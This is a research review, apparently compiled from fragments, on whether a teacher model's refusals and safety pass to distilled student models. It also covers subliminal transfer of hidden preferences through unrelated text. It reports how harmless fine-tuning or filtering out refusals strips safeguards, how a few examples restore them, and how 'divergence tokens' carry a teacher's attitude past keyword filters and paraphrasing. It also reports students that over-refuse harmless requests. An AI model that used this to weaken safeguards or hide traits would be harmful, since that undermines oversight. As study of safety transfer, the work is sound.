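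*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a question was in a model's distillation data. The researchers found that a distilled model gives more of its tokens a probability close to 1 when it answers a question it was trained on. In one experiment, their method found 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An auditor could try it with dangerous requests to see whether the distillation data included any. But the researchers tested it on reasoning problems, and it doesn't identify who wrote the answers.

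*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to tracing individual behaviors. Its method compares how probable each step of a distilled model's response is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. A step that is far more probable under the teacher probably came from the teacher. Applied to a refusal, the method could in principle separate the decision to refuse from the wording and the reasons. But it would require the teacher's probabilities for text the distilled model wrote, which the owners of closed models don't provide. Also, if the original student already had some safety training, it may give "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" a high probability too, and then the comparison can't attribute the sentence to the teacher.

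## Experiments on whether refusals survive distillation

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that student models pick up their teacher's safety habits, while Anthropic and OpenAI warn that distilled models lose them. Experiments seem to support both claims, and in some, a student became less safe after training on its teacher's refusals. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whether the training text contained clear refusals and whether the student could already refuse before training.

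### Three ways to end up without refusals

A student may answer a dangerous question that its teacher would decline for any of three reasons:

- The developer never sampled the teacher's refusals. It sent only harmless requests, so the teacher had nothing to decline.
- The developer collected refusals and then deleted them, as Hartford did.
- The student had safety training of its own, and the new training wore it away.

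If a student never saw its teacher's refusals, only someone with the developer's records can tell whether the developer failed to collect them or discarded them. It is easier to recognize when a student has lost safety training it already had, because it refuses less than it did before. To detect this loss, researchers have to compare the student with the model it started from as well as with the teacher. Many experiments report only the comparison with the teacher, or start from a base model that rarely refused in the first place.

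### Training text that contains refusals

Gudibande and colleagues started with base models as students, which had little safety training to lose. The researchers gave the students sentence openings that tend to attract offensive endings and scored the completions with an automated tool. The more ChatGPT text the students had trained on, up to 150 million tokens, the less toxic their completions were.

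The student models' factual accuracy got worse. The larger LLaMA model answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before training on the public's conversations with ChatGPT and 15% afterward, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Training it instead on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions raised its accuracy to 27%. The students improved at what their data covered, and the public's conversations evidently covered ChatGPT's polite manner better than its knowledge. Refusals could also depend on what the data covers. But the safety test measured only whether models declined to finish rude sentences, which is much easier than recognizing a dangerous chemistry question.

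After counting how nine models begin their refusals, Li and colleagues measured refusal directly. They fine-tuned three open models on 50 answers from Claude 3 Opus, then sent the models the same 510 unsuitable requests as before. For comparison, they trained each model on 50 of its own refusals, reworded to begin with one stock phrase.

| Student | Refusal rate before | After its own reworded refusals | After Claude's answers |
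|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.7% | 86.7–88.4% | 92.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.6% | 86.7–88.6% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.5% | 89.8–91.0% | 92.7% |

All three students came close to Claude's own rate of 94.5%. But training Llama only on its own refusals produced more than half of its gain. The Vicuna models are better evidence of inheritance, because training on Claude's answers raised their rates by at least four points more than training on their own answers did.

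The 50 training requests seem to come from the 510 in the test. But the researchers chose only requests that the student had already handled safely, so memorizing those answers couldn't raise its score. A more serious problem is that every test request called for some kind of refusal, so a student that had started refusing harmless requests too would have looked like a success.

Llama also picked up features of Claude's style and used them more often than Claude did. After the training, it began 89% of its answers with "I apologize", compared with 58% for Claude. Before the training, it mostly refused in a sentence or two. Afterward, it usually added advice or an explanation, again more often than Claude.

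### How few refusals a student needs

Using only fifty examples is not unusual. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) included 200 dangerous requests in its training set of 2,000 examples, citing a 2023 finding that a small amount of safety data makes a model much less harmful. The other 1,800 came from Alpaca, an early dataset written by an OpenAI model.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the wording of a refusal from its reasons. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on three versions of 256 safety examples. The answers contained only a refusal statement in the first version, only the reasons for refusing in the second, and both in the third. They then sent the models harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

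| Content of the 256 safety answers | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Reasons only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
| Both | 2% | 39–41% |

All three versions taught the model to decline nearly all the harmful requests. The version with only the reasons led to the fewest mistakes on harmless requests. When trained on 2,048 refusal statements without reasons, the model answered only 16% to 20% of the harmless requests.

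This result complicates filtering out a teacher's refusals. A filter that searches for "I'm sorry, but I can't" might delete the apology but keep a paragraph about why picking a neighbor's lock is wrong. A student trained on the remaining text could still learn to refuse, in words unlike the teacher's.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten safety examples made reasoning models almost as safe as about 1,000 did, and sometimes safer. The paper's explanation is that the models had already learned in pre-training which requests were harmful, and the examples only led them to act on it. The drawback was again too much refusing. A model trained on a set of ten that contained only harmful requests refused many harmless ones.

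Careless filtering might therefore leave enough refusals to affect the trained model. Suppose a lab collects a million answers, one in 1,000 is a refusal, and its filter catches 90% of the refusals. A hundred remain, twice as many as Li and colleagues used. But the 50 safe answers in their experiment were the whole training set, and safety examples made up a tenth of the training set in *Think Before Refusal*. None of these studies tested whether a hundred refusals still have an effect when mixed with a million other answers.

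### Refusals that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a closed model's caution to open models but made them less safe. They sent about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three open chat models on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, which was 3.1% for o1-mini.

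| Student | Before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small increase could be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant when the researchers repeated the training. The increases for Gemma and Qwen were still significant.

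The researchers put much of the blame on the kind of refusals o1-mini writes. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject, for example by explaining a controversial piece of history or going along with part of a role-play. A student model that copies boundary answers may learn to engage with the subject without learning where o1-mini stops.

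When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started. Removing the other answers also cut the dataset by roughly two-fifths. Less training might explain why Gemma suffered less damage, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen improved.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar problem in written reasoning. They collected DeepSeek-R1's answers to harmful requests, used a safety filter to keep 1,000 safe ones, and fine-tuned four reasoning models on them. The training lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's rate of unsafe answers to plainly worded harmful questions from 60% to 20%. Against an automated method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

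R1's reasoning often rejected the harmful request but was indecisive about whether to go along with its framing, such as by playing a character the prompt had assigned. The filter missed this indecision because it contained nothing harmful. In a test with 250 examples, deleting every other kind of risky reasoning did not help, but deleting the indecisive examples as well cut unsafe answers from 45% to 21%.

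The researchers then instructed R1 to refuse immediately, without considering alternatives, and trained the students on the new answers. The 7-billion-parameter student's unsafe answers fell to 4% on plain questions and 12% against the rewriting method. That student also wrongly refused 6.7% of harmless requests, up from 0.8%.

Distillers usually can't collect a closed model's full reasoning, so the data in this study closest to theirs is the version that paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal and no reasoning. Across three kinds of test, Qwen3-14B's unsafe answers fell from 60% to 1%, but its score on a programming test also fell from 64% to 26%. The 7-billion-parameter student's unsafe answers stayed at 63%. Perhaps it still reasoned before answering when tested, and had learned nothing about that reasoning from the bare refusals.

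A stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained student models on several teachers' reasoning about safety. The students remained less safe than their teachers, and the gap did not depend simply on the teacher's size or ability.

Student models may also learn a shallower kind of refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a Llama model trained on R1's answers whose decision to refuse depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that the student had learned the form of deliberation without its full function. But the two models differ in many other ways, so distillation is only one possible cause of the difference.

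### A medical model trained on harmless answers

The most quoted numbers on lost refusals come from *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), by Jahan and Sun. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers at a cost of about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests, on subjects such as drug misuse and forged licenses, to Meditron, the fine-tuned model and the original Llama. A larger test used 5,000 automatically generated harmful prompts. They used an automated classifier to label answers as safe or unsafe.

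| Model | Failed to refuse (50 prompts) | Unsafe answers (50 prompts) | Unsafe answers (5,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

Most of the gap between the trained Llama, which failed to refuse 94% of the requests, and Meditron, which failed to refuse 14%, existed before training. Llama already failed to refuse 78%, 64 points more than Meditron, and training added another 16 points, or eight of the 50 prompts. The 64-point gap remained because the researchers never sampled Meditron's refusals. The 16-point increase is a loss of refusals that Llama had before training. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance in the 50-prompt test, since unsafe answers also rose in the larger test.

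The teacher's results are hard to reconcile. If Meditron failed to refuse only 14% of the 50 requests, it gave substantive answers to seven. Yet the classifier marked 33 of its answers as unsafe, so at least 26 must have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. Some may have opened with a warning and then given harmful details, or one of the two measures may be unreliable. Either way, Meditron was a poor example of a safe teacher. By the classifier's verdicts, it was less safe on these prompts than the untrained Llama.

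The classifier marked 43 of the student's 50 answers as unsafe and 33 of Meditron's, and its verdicts on the two models matched on 40 prompts. The ten mismatches equal the difference between the totals, so the student gave an unsafe answer to every prompt on which Meditron did. Some of the student's unsafe behavior may therefore be inherited from Meditron rather than the result of lost caution. But a large overlap was likely anyway, because the student answered so many prompts unsafely.

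Students trained on more harmless answers were less safe. Those trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe responses to 76% of the 50 prompts, and those trained on 10,000 gave unsafe responses to 86%. Jahan and Sun conclude that skills transfer but safety does not. Their experiment can't show whether the teacher contributed to the loss of safety, because they did not train a comparison model on medical answers written by people.

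### Harmless training without a teacher

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) compared students trained with and without a teacher. The students were small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that already refused most harmful requests. All of them trained on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions with human-written answers. Each distilled student also learned from a larger model in its own family. Half of its training objective rewarded matching the teacher's token probabilities, and the other half rewarded predicting Dolly's answers. The comparison students trained on Dolly's answers alone.

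The researchers also varied the format of the text. The chat format includes special markers showing where each user and assistant turn begins, and the plain format omits them. All the models used the chat format during testing. For each student, the table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where distillation did the most damage.

| Student and test | Before | Dolly alone, chat format | Distillation, chat format | Distillation, plain format |
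|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Gemma and Qwen lost about as much safety when trained on human-written answers as when trained on a teacher's answers. For these two models, the loss seems to come from further training on harmless text, whatever its source. Llama lost more when trained on a teacher's answers. On the study's two other tests, the same comparison isn't possible because some scores for training on Dolly alone appear to be fractions, while the rest are percentages.

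Removing the chat markers during training protected Gemma and Qwen almost completely, but Llama much less. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate these markers with refusing, and that thousands of helpful answers in the same format weaken the association. They attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their results suggest that whether it matches the teacher's format matters at least as much. When only the teacher or only the student used the chat format, Llama's rate on HarmBench stayed between 11% and 13%.

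The damage was also visible inside the models. At a given layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and calculated the "refusal direction" that separates the two averages:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

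Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was used to compare each model's refusal direction before and after distillation. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in the plain format, but only 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama in the chat format. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along Gemma's refusal direction also shrank by about half. Distillation had weakened these students' internal distinction between the two kinds of prompt, as well as their habit of apologizing.

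### Restoring a student's refusals

This kind of damage is easy to cause and can be easy to repair. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks. Before training, 1.5% of harmful requests succeeded. The figure rose to 7.6% after training on math problems, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after conversation summaries.

The researchers then trained each damaged model on a single two-sentence refusal, repeated ten times, and the success rate fell to zero for all three. They had used a search procedure to choose this refusal from 256 candidates, so an arbitrary one might be less effective. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model. Training on database queries had raised the success rate from zero to 12.4%, and training on ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, brought it back to zero.

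Refusals written by other models worked as well. A single sentence can't contain a policy on weapons, drugs and fraud, so the repaired models must have been using what they had learned in their original safety training.

Inheritance is harder to recognize when the model being trained already has safety training. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes its own chat model on Claude's programming answers, and the data includes a few refusals. The model may continue to refuse because those examples preserved its own safety training. It might even adopt Claude's apology, as Llama did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, while still deciding what to refuse based on the laboratory's earlier training.

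Training a student model on text unrelated to safety can weaken its refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that, in some circumstances, such text can also transmit a teacher's own weakened safety.

### Published reasoning models

Audits of published models give very different estimates of how much distillation reduces safety. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On a set of harmful prompts, the average safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers.

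*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a far smaller difference. The six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers identified risky content correctly 74.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the models they were built from. With added safety training, they reached 83.1%.

The two audits measured different abilities. A model can recognize that a request is dangerous and answer it anyway, so distillation could leave recognition almost intact while greatly reducing refusals. The choice of baseline also affects how much safety a student appears to have lost. DeepSeek built some of its R1 students from base models, including the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. If an audit compares such a student with Meta's finished chat model, part of the gap exists because the student never received Meta's safety training.

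*DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers suggest that distillation passes on explicit knowledge but loses implicit limits. The experiments with Claude's and o1-mini's answers suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of this: a student learns limits when the training text states them explicitly.

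### The companies' claim about lost safeguards

Anthropic's claim is probably right for a student model trained only on programming, math and tool use, since such data contains few refusals. The medical experiment shows that a student can learn from thousands of a model's answers without learning to refuse as that model does.

The claim is weaker for the laboratories that allegedly fed their own users' conversations to Claude, because Claude probably declined some of those requests. If the laboratories kept the refusals, the experiment with 50 Claude answers suggests that even a few could affect a student. Whether the students became safer would also depend on how Claude refused, since short, clear refusals helped most students but careful discussions of a sensitive subject sometimes did harm.

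Distillation can also reduce safety by weakening the student's own safety training, an effect the companies don't distinguish in their warnings. But the experiments with Dolly and with harmless tasks show that fine-tuning can have this effect even without copying a closed model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open chat model on its own doctors' notes runs much the same risk.

The effect of distillation on refusals therefore depends heavily on the order of training. If a laboratory trains a finished chat model on Claude's answers and releases it without further work, the model may refuse less than it did before. Starting with a base model and adding safety training last avoids this problem, because there is no earlier safety training for distillation to damage. A few well-chosen examples can also repair much of the damage, so a distilled model's readiness to answer dangerous requests reflects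 its developer's priorities more than the effects of distillation.

None of these experiments reproduces the disputed campaigns. The largest student had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest models from the accused laboratories, and the researchers typically used at most tens of thousands of answers. In several experiments, they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

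## Experiments on values that pass through unrelated data

A developer who deletes every refusal from a teacher's answers may still pass on some of the teacher's leanings to the student. In several experiments, students picked up a preference or an attitude to risk from text that never mentioned it, such as lists of numbers or correct answers to science questions. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, which isn't possible for a company copying a competitor's closed model. But some experiments from 2026 also found the effect between models from different companies.

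### Preferences learned from lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in 2026. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models:

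1. They gave a chat model a hidden instruction such as "You love cats." This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that referred to the animal.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same chat model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They asked this student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, and counted how often it named the cat.

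The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student model was trained on a million lists from a copy of itself that favored cats. The student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. When the teacher generated its numbers under a neutral instruction, training on them hardly moved the student's internal state toward the animal, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each answer, so the preference depends on the order of the numbers and not only on which ones the teacher generated.

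Blank and colleagues explain the transfer as follows. The instruction to love cats slightly changes the probability of every token the teacher might write, including digits. For example, it might raise the chance of a 7 at some point in a list from 10% to 11%. Nobody could infer a love of cats from that, but a student with the same weights can reproduce thousands of these small changes by undergoing roughly the same internal change that the instruction caused in the teacher.

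To find this internal change, the researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) with and without the instruction and averaged the difference. Adding this average difference to a model's activations is called steering. A steered model with no instruction wrote lists that passed on the preference. Fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference. Steering also predicted which preferences would transfer. It couldn't make the Qwen model favor raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals from numbers either.

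The link between a number and an animal seems to be arbitrary and specific to a particular set of weights. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers, without a teacher, and changed the models' favorite animal just by leaving out selected numbers. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds. These preliminary results suggest why a student model from another company would usually not pick up the signal.

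### The theorem about a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about students that share their teacher's starting weights. Let Δ be the change that extra training made to the teacher's weights. On the text used for distillation, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* measures how much each output changes with a small change in each weight. In Zhang and Chen's (2026) restatement of the proof in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a student that takes one small step toward matching those outputs changes its weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.

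To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. This inner product is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions. Here it is

$$\Delta\cdot(J^{\top}J\Delta)=(J\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

which is a squared length and can't be negative. A small imitation step therefore can't point away from the teacher's own change, whatever the training text is about.

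Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is their sum. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 2 and lowers its second by 1, so its output rises by 1. The student is trained to match only that output, which raises both of its weights by 0.1. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two models' weight changes is still positive, at 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

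The theorem covers only one small step near the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands. The inner product can also be zero if the training text reflects nothing that changed in the teacher. And a step in the teacher's general direction does not necessarily give the student any particular trait.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small image classifier. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, the student recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

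The student's steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition 78% of the time. Their average cosine similarity with the direction that improved recognition was only 0.008. Removing that small component from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The component was enough to teach digit recognition, despite its size, because it usually pointed in the same direction.

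Students learn less about a teacher from its ordinary outputs than from its spare outputs on noise. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in one set of pictures, then trained students to match its outputs only on handwritten digits. A narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while two convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up essentially none. Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, what passes between them depends on the kind of network and on which outputs the student is trained to match.

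The theorem doesn't apply to a student built by another company, because it compares two changes to the same set of weights. A given weight in Claude has no counterpart in Kimi, and if two models have different numbers of weights, the inner product isn't defined. The gap between the two models' outputs also reflects every difference in their training, not just one change to the teacher. The theorem is more relevant when a company distills one copy of a model into another, or when teacher and student come from the same open-weight base model.

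### Transfer between different models

Transfer between different models can still happen, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and experiments have given conflicting results on how often it does. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Llama student was trained on the same million number lists that gave a Qwen student its preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

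*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that was trained to count letters and then answered unrelated instructions. A student that began as the same Qwen model became much better at counting letters after training on those answers, reaching 59.8% accuracy in the best case. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's answers.

Blank and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in how models represent a concept internally. Steering OLMo with its own animal and emotion directions made it worse at predicting numbers written by similarly instructed Qwen models. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer between base models did not require the same starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. A shared start evidently still helps a great deal.

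Ordinary language may also carry traits between models better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Shah and colleagues that found this, and a study by Draganov and colleagues in which natural-language text carried a trait across model families. This may be because different models learn similar meanings for words, while an association between a number such as 713 and elephants is specific to one model.

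Preference data can carry a trait too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that takes existing pairs of answers, one marked as better, and selects pairs that favor a hidden instruction. Each pair gets the score

$$w=\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the better answer, *y*⁻ the worse one and *s* the instruction. The score is high if the instruction makes a model lean further toward the better answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs moved different student models toward the trait in the instruction, even though no biased teacher had written the answers. A closed model's leanings might pass this way when it grades another developer's replies, although an ordinary grader doesn't pick pairs to maximize the effect.

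### Opposed teachers and correct answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for copying between companies. Tang and Yen made two opposed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as teachers, had both answer the same science and technical questions correctly, and trained smaller student models on the answers. They use "imprinting" to mean a shift in a student's behavior that depends on which teacher wrote its training text.

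The researchers trained the two teachers on 22 unfinished sentences about decisions at work, each with two possible endings. In one sentence, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's activations toward the opposite ending, so that the model had to learn to resist it.

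In each scenario of the ManagerBench test, a model running an operation chooses between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of the scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%.

The researchers started with a pool of 16,364 questions and kept the 6,943 that the original model, both opposed versions and a neutrally trained control had each answered correctly at least once. All students of a given teacher family were therefore trained on the same questions with correct answers, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

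The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Tang and Yen repeated the whole procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. The table shows how often each student avoided harm and the gap in percentage points between students of the two opposed teachers.

| Teacher family | Student | Before | Original teacher | Harm-accepting | Harm-avoiding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
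| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

The teacher and student don't need to share a developer, since IBM's Granite picked up a large difference from Alibaba's teachers. Ministral learned little from Mistral's own teachers, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee a strong effect either. Weaker teachers don't easily explain the Mistral family's weaker results, because its two opposed teachers differed by 27 points on the test, nearly as much as the 31 points between the Qwen3 teachers. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

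The largest gaps, 27.7 points for the Qwen student and 23.5 for Granite, each come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs are still large, at about 23 points for Qwen and 20 for Granite.

In one scenario, a delivery company could halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The two Granite students listed similar benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher called the risk acceptable and chose speed, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety. General caution may explain part of this difference, because students of the harm-avoiding teacher also gave up their goals more often when only property was at stake.

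### Divergence tokens

The researchers gave both teachers the same preceding text at each position in an answer and recorded which token each predicted as most likely. A token in the answer is a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. Only about 2% of tokens met this definition.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues had already identified such tokens in the number experiments, and leaving them out of training removed most of the transfer. Tang and Yen tried the same with the science answers. As a control, they left out an equal number of randomly chosen positions.

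| Student | Gap with all tokens | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

For Granite, 2% of the text accounted for more than half of the effect. The Qwen result is less certain, since the gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points across ordinary training runs, and 19.6 falls within that range. A significant gap remained for both students, so something else in the answers must also transmit the teacher's attitude.

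Someone reading the answers would not notice these tokens. The forty most frequent ones for each teacher include punctuation and words such as "the", "more" and "with", but none about harm or safety. The same word can also be a divergence token in one place and not in another. "How" was one in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's. A keyword filter therefore can't remove the signal. Finding the tokens requires running both the teacher and a second, contrasting version of it on a chosen text, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

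### Rewriting, mixing and later training

Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing, an obvious defense, destroyed the signal in their experiment. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the Qwen3 teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher.

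The rewriting was probably too faithful to remove the signal. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new text, and about 65% were divergence tokens again. For words from randomly chosen positions, the figure was between 6% and 12%.

Tang and Yen also found the effect without training students on the teacher's text. They used on-policy distillation, in which the teachers only scored the students' own answers. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher later avoided harm less often, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite. A developer couldn't normally use this method with a closed model.

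Mixing teachers weakens the effect. When half of the answers came from the original Qwen3 model instead of the harm-accepting one, the Qwen student was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained on the original model's answers alone. For the Granite student, this took three-quarters of the answers. A laboratory that mixes one company's answers with a lot of other text would probably dilute that company's influence similarly.

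Tang and Yen then gave students of the original and harm-accepting teachers further preference training on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. All of the students became more cautious, but the difference between the teachers persisted:

| Student | Original teacher, before and after | Harm-accepting teacher, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% → 52.1% | 31.0% → 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7% → 72.5% | 28.1% → 65.5% |

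Granite's gap shrank from 17 points to 7, while Qwen's barely changed. Even so, the Granite student trained on the harm-accepting teacher's outputs ended up far more cautious than Granite was at the start. A developer's later training can therefore outweigh the teacher's influence without erasing it.

Tang and Yen also tested refusals directly and found no consistent difference between students of opposed teachers. But the teachers' own refusals hardly differed. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher complied 5.5% of the time and the harm-avoiding one 5.0%. The experiment was designed to change a teacher's attitude to trade-offs without changing its refusals, so the students had almost no difference in refusals to inherit. It can't show whether such a difference would have passed through science answers.

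### How much lost safety passes on

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* examines refusals, but only with students that started from the same model as their teachers. The researchers weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse by steering them, at several strengths, against their refusal direction. The weakened models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained fresh copies of the original models on the answers. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that succeeded.

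| Steering strength | Llama 2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The study measures how much of the teacher's lost safety passes to the student by dividing the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's. At the highest steering strength, the Qwen student's rate of unsafe answers was 54 points above the control student's, and its teacher's rate was 88 points above the unsteered model's, so 61% of the loss passed to the student. The Llama students lost almost no safety until the teacher had become very unsafe, and then they took on 25% to 32% of its loss.

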